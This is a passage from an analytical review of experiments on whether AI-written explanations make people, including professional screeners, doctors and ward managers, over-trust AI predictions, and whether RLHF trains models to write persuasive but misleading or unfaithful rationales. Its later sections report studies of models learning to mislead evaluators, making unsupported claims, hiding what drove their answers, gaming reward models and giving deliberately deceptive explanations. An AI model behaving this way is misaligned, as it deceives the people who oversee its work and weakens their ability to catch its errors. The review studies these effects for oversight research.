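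| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results don't fit this conclusion well. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't raise acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance by about 14 points for right answers and 4 for wrong ones. In this sample, d′, which measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones,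 was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and about as high with traces as with two-sided arguments.

The measure that gives the paper its title, "false trust," has a similar problem. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with one-sided arguments and 40.9% with two-sided ones. Palod and colleagues attribute the 47.3% to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to groups at random, so participants in the other groups should have known just as little.

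The evidence is stronger that people who saw traces or one-sided arguments became more willing to accept answers in general, while people who saw both sides did not.

The experiment is too small to show whether explanations improved people's judgment. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18 and each difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.26. The largest difference, between traces and no explanation, is 0.42, or 1.6 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of about two. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because each person made several judgments and these aren't fully independent. Researchers would need about 170 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.28, the gap between one-sided arguments and no explanation.

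Much as in Si and colleagues' experiment, adding the opposing case to a one-sided argument barely changed d′ and mostly made people less willing to accept answers. Going by the acceptance rates in Palod and colleagues' data, one-sided arguments lead to more correct decisions than two-sided ones if the AI is right more than about 64% of the time. In Si and colleagues' data, the threshold is about 60%. Both figures treat accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, which favours anything that makes people more sceptical. With a system that is right nine times in ten, the same scepticism would cause more errors than it prevented.

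Participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces, even though the traces came from the model that had solved the problem and the arguments came from a different model. An organisation that chose the explanations that overseers found most helpful would have picked the one-sided arguments, and participants accepted wrong answers most often when shown those arguments.

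An unhelpful trace may still be useful as a warning that the answer is wrong. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The AI was wrong in about 56% of the cases with unhelpful traces and 45% of those with helpful ones, as calculated from the published percentages. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

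### Longer answers and wrong reasons

An explanation might raise confidence just because there is more to read. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by varying the length of explanations. They showed 179 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The shortest versions, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Depending on the model, short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words and long ones had a median of 64 to 115.

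Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person rates a random right answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one, where 50% is guessing. It was 57% with no explanation (a d′ of about 0.25) and 54% with a long one (about 0.14), and the statistical test moderately favoured no real difference between them.

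The models' ordinary explanations evidently conveyed little of the information about whether an answer was right that was available in the probabilities the models assigned internally to possible answers. Those probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. In a separate experiment, people who read the explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time.

People were much less confident when an explanation opened with "I am not sure" than when it opened with "I am sure", although the researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of how confident the model was. When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than people who had read ordinary explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, however, probably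 because they knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the AI's. When participants chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer was right 39% of the time.

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied this case with 160 people who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. The AI's answer was always right, but one group read explanations that described features of the wrong style.

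| Help received | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Change from first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

The results only weakly support the claim in the paper's abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later. People who had read wrong explanations did almost as well on the last test as people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.36). They scored nine points lower than people who had read correct explanations, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.085). The 2024 preprint of the study counted that result as support for the hypothesis, but the published version doesn't. The group with correct explanations had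 also started out ahead, and it improved no more than the group that had seen only answers.

Wrong explanations did clearer harm to how well people could describe the styles. A language model graded their written descriptions, which averaged 54.6 out of 100 after wrong explanations and 62.4 after bare answers (p = 0.046). Such harm would matter for overseers who need to recognise unusual cases, even if it didn't immediately lower their accuracy.

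The AI never made a mistake in this experiment, so the results don't show whether explanations make people accept more wrong answers. People accepted 92.5% of the AI's answers when the explanation fitted and 86.0% when it didn't (p = 0.021), which is somewhat encouraging because it means some of them noticed that something was wrong. However, they could open a description of each style and check the explanation against it, which many overseers can't do.

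### More acceptance, but not clearly worse judgment

Good evidence supports the claim that explanations make people accept more answers, including wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues found this before language models wrote the explanations, and both Kim and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues have found it since, with different tasks and with or without feedback. Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern in people's confidence. In the two experiments with usable rates, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 to 9 points.

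The evidence that explanations make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones is much weaker. Those two experiments provide three comparisons of d′ with and without a one-sided explanation, two from Kim and colleagues (one with sources and one without) and one from Palod and colleagues. The precision-weighted average change is a rise of about 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.10, so the true change in tasks like these could plausibly be anything from a drop of 0.1 to a rise of 0.3. That range includes a small loss of sensitivity, but not one as large as the fall from 1.09 to 0.76 in the invented example of an AI with 70 right predictions in 100. Marusich and colleagues' unplanned comparison suggests a loss, but they didn't report the rates needed to include it in this average.

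There is equally little proof that ordinary explanations improve people's judgment, though some kinds may. According to Spitzer and colleagues, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the AI's advice easier to check. The typical paragraph arguing for an answer seems mainly to make people more willing to accept it, whether or not it is correct. Whether that helps depends on how accurate the AI is and how much harm its errors do.

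None of these experiments made people choose between a worse AI that gives reasons and a better one that doesn't, but Kim and colleagues' acceptance rates allow a rough estimate of how people would do with each. With an AI that explains its answers and is right 70% of the time, people would answer about 60% of questions correctly. With an AI that gives no explanations and is right 80% of the time, they would answer about 58% correctly, because they would reject so many of its right answers. This estimate assumes that acceptance rates stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes, and it relies on questions chosen to be misleading. On those assumptions, people using the worse system would score slightly higher in a trial, and a buyer might choose it. But people who knew the better system's record and accepted all its answers would be right 80% of the time.

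## Are professionals misled in the same way?

The experiments on language model explanations mostly tested laypeople on questions they knew little about. The university adviser reads student records for a living, and other overseers are doctors, ward managers or grant reviewers. Their knowledge could help them notice a bad argument, but they also have many cases to get through, which could leave them little time to use it.

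### Screening startups at MIT Solve

The most direct evidence comes from a preregistered field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds startups working on social problems. The programme received over 2,200 applications in 2024, more than its staff could comfortably read. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, studied the first round of selection, in which screeners remove about half of the applications before outside judges see the rest.

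Of the 228 screeners, 72 were experts, meaning MIT Solve staff, reviewers and other affiliates. The other 156 were business undergraduates and members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates from low-income families. Together they made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals drawn at random from 531 entries to a challenge on health equity. A proposal had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners regard three as objective (the proposal must have at least a prototype, address the challenge and use technology) and two as subjective (it must be complete and intelligible, and good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time).

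The language model GPT-4 judged each proposal on each criterion and estimated how likely it was to pass. The researchers set the pass mark at 75%, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary, and GPT-4 passed 20 proposals and rejected 28. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no advice, GPT-4's verdicts alone, or its verdicts with written reasons. Everyone could read the full application and open an AI-written summary, so even the "human-only" condition included some AI help.

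GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before giving its percentages, so the reasoning may have influenced the verdict. Lane and colleagues still treat the rationales as plausible narratives rather than accounts of how the model decided.

The table shows how often screeners made the same decision as GPT-4, calculated from the published effects. Screeners in the first column hadn't seen GPT-4's decision, so their figures show how often they would have agreed with it anyway.

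| GPT-4's verdict | No advice | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

The verdict alone had a large effect on all three kinds of decision. Adding reasons made no difference when GPT-4 passed a proposal, and the small drop in agreement for objective rejections could easily be due to chance (p = 0.689). For subjective rejections, reasons raised agreement by another 11.5 percentage points (p = 0.006).

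Explained advice raised agreement with subjective rejections by 32 points, but the explanations account for just over a third of that increase. Without a verdict-only group, which many trials of AI advice lack, readers might have credited the explanations with all of it.

Interviews with MIT Solve's staff suggest why reasons mattered more for subjective criteria. Screeners tended to give a proposal the benefit of the doubt if they saw no clear objective ground for rejecting it. A written argument can give them a reason to reject it. Arguments about subjective criteria are also harder to refute, because a screener can't check the application for whether an idea deserves a reviewer's time the way they can check it for a prototype.

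However, this contrast rests on few proposals. Judging from the agreement rates, GPT-4 rejected about 17 on subjective criteria and 11 on objective ones. The results for objective rejections are also less stable. When the researchers compared each screener's decisions across conditions, the effect of the verdict alone on objective rejections fell to about 10 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of the verdict with reasons fell to about 16 points. The effects on subjective rejections hardly changed.

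Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks for most of the screeners. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective criteria and gave reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. The researchers take this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more because they were looking for evidence to support their view.

Experts followed GPT-4's rejections about as much as non-experts did, whether or not it gave reasons. The one clear difference was that when GPT-4 passed a proposal, the increase in agreement from adding reasons came from non-experts. Experts made more consistent decisions when they worked alone or saw only GPT-4's verdict. The study counted people connected to MIT Solve as experts, including financial sponsors, and didn't measure anyone's skill at picking good proposals. A better test of skill might have found a larger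 difference.

### Did the reasons make the decisions worse?

More agreement with GPT-4 isn't necessarily bad, since screeners working alone passed 68% of proposals but MIT Solve wanted to remove at least half. To judge quality, the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with ratings from outside experts. The paper's conclusions changed somewhat between versions.

In a supplementary analysis in the first version, screeners who saw only the verdict chose better proposals than both the human-only group and the group given reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a 2025 conference paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that both groups with AI advice did better than people alone, and that reasons increased compliance without improving quality. It also reported signs that reasons led screeners to reject more unconventional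 proposals with high potential.

The 2026 version's findings about reasons are more negative. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the verdict alone improved decisions, but the verdict with reasons didn't. Reasons led screeners to reject substantially more good proposals. Wright describes all 228 screeners as experienced, but over two thirds were students or recent graduates, so the result tells us less about professionals than that description suggests.

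*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the 2026 version by the technology company Okoone, adds that reasons also led screeners to pass fewer weak proposals. If so, reasons made screeners more likely to reject proposals in general, and MIT Solve would lose some good startups while its judges would have less to read. Okoone is wrong that screeners accepted GPT-4's recommendations 67% of the time, because that average includes decisions by people who hadn't seen any recommendation.

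In every version, giving reasons with the verdict was no better than giving the verdict alone. It is less certain whether explained advice is better than no advice, because the conference paper and the 2026 version give different answers for what seems to be the same experiment.

Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reported a much larger effect in an ESSEC Knowledge podcast, *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. GPT-4 had rejected some proposals that the outside experts rated highly. Screeners who saw only the verdict accepted these wrong rejections 20% of the time, while those who also saw reasons accepted them 60% of the time.

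These are round numbers from a conversation, and they probably describe only a handful of proposals. In the first version, reasons raised agreement with all of GPT-4's rejections by only five points, from about 60% to 65%. If agreement with the wrong rejections rose by 40 points and agreement with the right ones didn't fall, at most one rejection in eight could have been wrong, which is three or four proposals out of 28.

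If Ayoubi's figures are correct, they would still be the strongest evidence so far that reasons can make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If two of the 28 rejections were wrong, screeners would have accepted about 63% of the right rejections without reasons and 65% with them, while their acceptance of the wrong ones rose from 20% to 60%. Their sensitivity (d′) to whether a rejection was right would have fallen from about 1.2 to about 0.1. The laboratory experiments with laypeople found no loss nearly that large.

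In this example, the overall quality of decisions would barely change. Screeners would correctly reject a slightly larger share of the 26 weak proposals but wrongly reject a much larger share of the two good ones, and these effects would nearly cancel. This could explain how reasons increased compliance without improving quality. A funder who cares most about finding a few exceptional startups would still be worse off.

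A decision counts as right here if it agreed with the outside experts (four in the 2026 version, according to Okoone), whether or not the startup later succeeded, which nobody could have known at the time. Random errors in the experts' ratings would make every group look less accurate without favouring any of them. A shared bias is more worrying. If the experts liked conventional proposals, for example, rejecting unconventional ones that might have done well would count as right.

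### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical diagnosis is a better test of professionals' knowledge, because there is usually a right answer and doctors have often learned what it was in earlier cases. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and people without clinical training made diagnostic decisions from images of skin lesions. According to DHInsights (2026), the help they received included a bare AI prediction and an explanation written by a language model.

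*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) appears to describe the same research. Non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. DHInsights reports that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations, possibly because any explanation makes the prediction more persuasive.

The first of these results is about the advice, and the second is about the reasons given for it. Clinicians may resist wrong advice better than laypeople do and still be more likely to accept it when it comes with an explanation. To find out, we would need to know how often clinicians were right with no advice, with correct and incorrect predictions alone, and with the same predictions plus reasons.

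The laypeople's deference isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Suppose an AI chooses the right one of two diagnoses 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of the person using it. The person's own accuracy then determines who is usually right when they disagree:

| | Layperson | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right without help | 60% | 85% |
| Disagrees with the AI | 44% of cases | 29% of cases |
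| AI is right when they disagree | 73% | 41% |
| Accuracy if they always give in | 80% | 80% |

The layperson gains 20 points by always deferring to the AI, even when it is wrong, while the doctor loses five. An explanation that makes both of them defer would therefore help the layperson and hurt the doctor. A persuasive rationale can do more harm to professionals because their own judgment is better.

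This might also explain why expertise seems to have protected clinicians more than MIT Solve's experts. Someone who has learned what malignant lesions look like has independent evidence for checking the AI's answer. MIT Solve's experts had a sense of which proposals were good, but screeners rarely find out what happened to the startups they rejected. If this explanation is right, the university adviser is probably somewhere in between, with plenty of experience but slow and incomplete feedback.

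### Where ward managers looked

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues studied how professionals divide their attention between an AI's reasons and the evidence. They tested a scheduling system with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants and planned shifts regularly. The other four were nurses. The system suggested changes to a monthly schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off when the ward would have too many staff.

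Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with them, in random order, while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The explanations were very short, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Fixed rules produced the suggestions, and each explanation named the problem that the suggested change would reduce most. The explanations were therefore faithful, though incomplete, unlike many language model rationales.

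| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, out of seven (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

Explanations drew people's eyes away from the schedule, which they needed to check the suggestions. But the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions people accepted or how confident they felt.

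Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that explanations replaced independent checking and served mainly as reassurance. That is possible, but the eye movements alone don't prove it. Any extra text takes up a share of viewing time, and the total time people spent on each part of the screen didn't change reliably. People may also have needed to check less once they knew what a suggestion was for. The researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted but didn't assess whether those suggestions were good, so we can't tell if the explanations changed the quality of the decisions.

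The finding that acceptance didn't change is also weak evidence. An effect as large as the one for subjective rejections at MIT Solve would mean about 0.7 more suggestions accepted out of six, which a study of 16 people could easily miss. Some participants never noticed the explanations, and a three-word reason gives a reader much less to be persuaded by than GPT-4's paragraphs do.

Participants mostly liked the explanations. Eleven found them meaningful and useful, and several reported being more willing to act on the advice, but on average participants accepted no more of it. Professionals, like the investors who distrusted AI but followed its advice, are apparently poor at describing what influences them.

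The same study tested whether showing uncertainty would help. Forecasts of staffing needs came with a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. Many participants looked at the band's height instead of its width, even with a note explaining how to read it, which suggests that people with years of experience planning shifts don't necessarily know how to read a statistical warning. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of seven, but they did about as well as before at finding the days that needed action.

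### When there is no right answer

Professionals also make judgment calls with several defensible answers. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, tested how much an AI influences such decisions. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four decisions about the analysis each had two reasonable options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

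The practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly half expected if the agent had no influence. When they had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised their chance of switching by 53 percentage points. The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. Steering that choice directly had an effect of 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). However, in an unplanned analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations.

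Both options were defensible, so we can't say the practitioners were misled into accepting wrong predictions. Going along with a competent assistant on a close call may even be a reasonable way to save effort. But an organisation that relies on an expert for independent judgment would have got little of it here. The experiment also had no group that saw the agent's preference without its arguments, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the preference itself.

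Afterwards, 77% of the practitioners justified their choices with the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A manager who asked them to explain their decisions would have heard fluent, professional reasons, with little sign that a coin flip was behind them. Asking overseers to write down why they accepted a prediction may therefore not show whether they checked it.

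### Time and caseload

In a working-paper version of the MIT Solve study, Lane and Boussioux (2025) attribute the extra reliance on explained advice to the high mental load of rapid screening. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every screener had two and a half minutes per proposal and there was no comparison group with more time. A test would need to randomly vary the time limit or the number of cases, with and without explanations.

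Screeners took about as long with reasons as without, so any time they spent reading GPT-4's reasons left less for the application itself. Those reasons ran to about 200 words. If each of the five verdicts came with that much text, a typical reader would need around four minutes to read it all, longer than the time limit for the whole decision. The ward managers had no time limit, but their eye movements suggest a similar trade-off.

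Rationales could also save professionals time, as they did for the laypeople who checked claims by reading ChatGPT's explanations instead of the source passages. A professional with a long queue has a strong reason to do this too, and would run the same risk of being misled when the model is wrong.

Organisations often add another reviewer to catch one person's mistakes. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each proposal independently, and they discuss it only if they disagree. Suppose two screeners each reject proposals at the rates in the first table, and GPT-4 has rejected a proposal on subjective criteria. Both screeners would reject it, with no discussion, about 6% of the time without advice, 19% with GPT-4's verdict, and 31% with its reasons.

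Ayoubi's figures imply that two screeners would both reject 4% of the good proposals GPT-4 wrongly rejected if they saw only its verdict, and 36% if they also saw its reasons. This assumes that the screeners make mistakes independently. If both read the same persuasive paragraph, they will probably agree more often, and the second screener will catch even fewer errors.

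## Does training for human approval produce more misleading rationales?

Developers train language models partly on what people like to read, which may make the rationales for their predictions more persuasive. Suppose a system tells the university adviser that a student will fail, and gives convincing but bad reasons. Its training may have favoured convincing rationales over accurate ones. The system may also simply have been wrong about the student, and its reasons may reflect that error. Or someone may have instructed it to argue that the student will fail, whatever the record shows.

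The adviser would see much the same paragraph in each case, but the remedies differ. Better data or a more accurate model would reduce honest errors, but might not help if training rewards persuasion or if someone has ordered a misleading argument.

### How raters' tastes get into a model

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

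This process rewards truth only as far as raters notice it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that people with little time miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model learns these preferences along with the preference for correct answers, and the language model then learns to satisfy them all. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found one such preference in data from the AI company Anthropic, where raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering.

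### The arithmetic of selection

To estimate how much rhetoric training for human approval could add, suppose an answer's approval is the sum of its truth (how accurate it is) and its rhetoric (everything else that makes raters like it). Suppose also that truth and rhetoric vary independently across the answers a model might give to a question, and that both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 for truth and 2 for rhetoric. Approval then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24.

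The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Approval has a standard deviation of √5 (its variance is 5), so picking the most approved of 16 answers raises approval by about 3.95. Truth accounts for one fifth of the variance in approval, so it accounts for one fifth of the gain, or 0.79. The other 3.16 comes from rhetoric. If approval had depended only on truth, the same selection would have raised truth by 1.77.

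The chosen answers are still truer than average, but approval predicts their truth less well. The correlation between approval and truth is 0.45 among all answers and about 0.26 among the winners of many such contests, because the winners all have high approval and it varies less among them. An overseer who shares the raters' tastes and trusts the more convincing of two answers would pick the truer one about 65% of the time if the two came from all answers, and about 58% if both were winners.

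The result depends heavily on the assumption that truth and rhetoric are unrelated. If their correlation is ρ, the gain in truth is

1.77 × (1 + 2ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ).

Selecting for approval improves truth more when true answers are easier to argue for. With a correlation of 0.5 between truth and ease of arguing, truth rises by 1.33, which is close to the maximum. With a correlation of −0.5, truth doesn't improve, and with −0.7 it falls by 0.48. The correlation could be negative if accurate answers need dull qualifications that raters dislike.

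The result also depends on the other assumptions. The 2-to-1 ratio is invented, and careful raters with more time would give rhetoric less weight. RLHF can apply much stronger selection than picking one answer in 16 because it changes the model itself. If extremely persuasive answers are more common than a bell curve implies, more of the winning answers' approval will come from rhetoric.

### A famous experiment and its flaw

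Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students, who could run their own tests, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

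The researchers compared small open models before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, which roughly matched how the evaluators checked programs.

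| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, after | Evaluators' error rate, before | Evaluators' error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The evaluators made more mistakes even though they put in as much effort as before, and in the first row they were wrong more than half the time. They seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A lower acceptance threshold can't easily explain the extra mistakes, because about half the answers in the reading task with the general reward were right, so accepting more answers of both kinds would have prevented roughly as many errors as it caused.

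After RLHF, the model's arguments had fewer obvious flaws for evaluators to catch. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the model's invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator cited made-up statistics from an argument as a reason for agreeing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious problem in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model received none of the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

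Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They had no human evaluators, so they couldn't measure how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. They also found that the software had cut off the text of about a third of the programming problems, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect in the programming task.

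Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They argue that people who rate AI answers often have no time to check long sources, so a reward model that couldn't see the passage was realistic. That reasonably describes some rating work, but the original paper didn't mention this part of the design, and many readers took the result as evidence about ordinary RLHF.

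Both results fit the arithmetic above. When raters have no way to tell whether an answer is true, training for approval selects only for rhetoric, and the original reading task came close to this extreme. The rerun showed that the same training can make answers much more accurate when raters can tell. Wen and colleagues also report that when they rewarded actual correctness, the models improved and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

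For the tutoring system, much depends on whether the raters knew which students later graduated when they compared the paragraphs about them. If they didn't, they could reward a prediction only for sounding plausible.

### Claims that drift from the facts

A virtual shop experiment makes it easier to separate honest error from the effects of approval training. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues had an AI assistant advise customers who could see only product prices. The assistant had data showing that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, data showing that it lacked the feature, or no information about the feature.

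Before RLHF, the small model Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 12% of cases where the data showed it didn't, and in 21% of cases where the data didn't mention the feature. After RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, those shares rose to 68% and 85%. The experiment had equal numbers of each kind of case, so the share of its positive claims that the data supported fell from about 73% to 39%.

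When the researchers questioned the model separately in multiple-choice form, they found that its internal estimates had changed much less than its claims. An honest error would have shown up in both, so the model hadn't simply become confused about the products. But the model was small, and the shop was another setting in which people could hardly reward truth, because customers couldn't check the feature before buying.

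In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) came close to carrying out the selection calculation with real people. Across three experiments, almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models. In one condition, a reward model selected the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness from 12 or more candidates at each turn. With open models, this moved people's opinions by another 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The more persuasive replies evidently tended to be slightly less accurate.

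However, the false claims don't seem to have made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't more persuasive. Replies with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. If rationales work similarly, a long list of facts about a student could be more convincing and less reliable than a short one.

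### Sincere in tone, unfaithful in content

Approval training can also make a rationale less faithful to how the model reached its answer. Raters and reward models score only the text, so a tidy rationale gets the same score whether or not its reasons contributed to the answer. A model can learn to write unfaithful rationales without any instruction or plan to deceive, and readers can't identify them by their tone.

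Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (*Truthful or Fabricated?*, 2025) tested this by giving a small Llama model maths problems along with a worked solution it wasn't supposed to use. The model used it anyway. Its accuracy was 18 points higher than when the researchers gave it the solution to an unrelated problem instead, yet its explanations almost never mentioned the solution. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) had used similar tests, which change a cue in the prompt and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue.

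Ferreira and colleagues then used a reward model to choose the best of 16 responses. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The advantage of having the right solution also shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so this isn't clear evidence of more hidden copying.

A second task gives better evidence. The model was told not to rely on stereotypes, then had to choose "his" or "her" for a person with a stated profession. Selection raised the share of stereotypical choices from 57% to 72%. The gap between prompts that named the profession and prompts that said only "person" grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, so the profession influenced more of the choices. The share of explanations that acknowledged it rose only from 23% to 30%.

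These tests plant a cue for the model to hide, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard test questions. Models that produce reasoning traces were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows, so an overseer who sees only the answer may get the less faithful account. It also cites a finding that reasoning can appear faithful but leave out key factors, so a reader still can't tell what drove the decision.

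Rewarding each step of the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models can learn to write steps that a reward model rates as sound but that have no bearing on the final answer.

### When someone tells the model to mislead

Researchers have also instructed models to argue for falsehoods. These experiments show how far a misleading rationale can sway people, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

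Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, showed 589 people true and false news headlines. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. The feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. These are the average final ratings, calculated from the published regression:

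| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The deceptive label caused most of the shift toward wrong beliefs. Adding an explanation moved ratings about another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, enough for people to find false headlines slightly more believable than true ones. In a parallel experiment with trivia, explanations had no significant extra effect. Participants were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation didn't logically support it.

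The paper's title comes from a different comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the text and the table differ on whether one of the two estimates is for headlines or trivia. The difference also doesn't prove that deceptive explanations are better arguments, because people who already lean towards the right answer have less room to change their beliefs when an honest explanation agrees with them.

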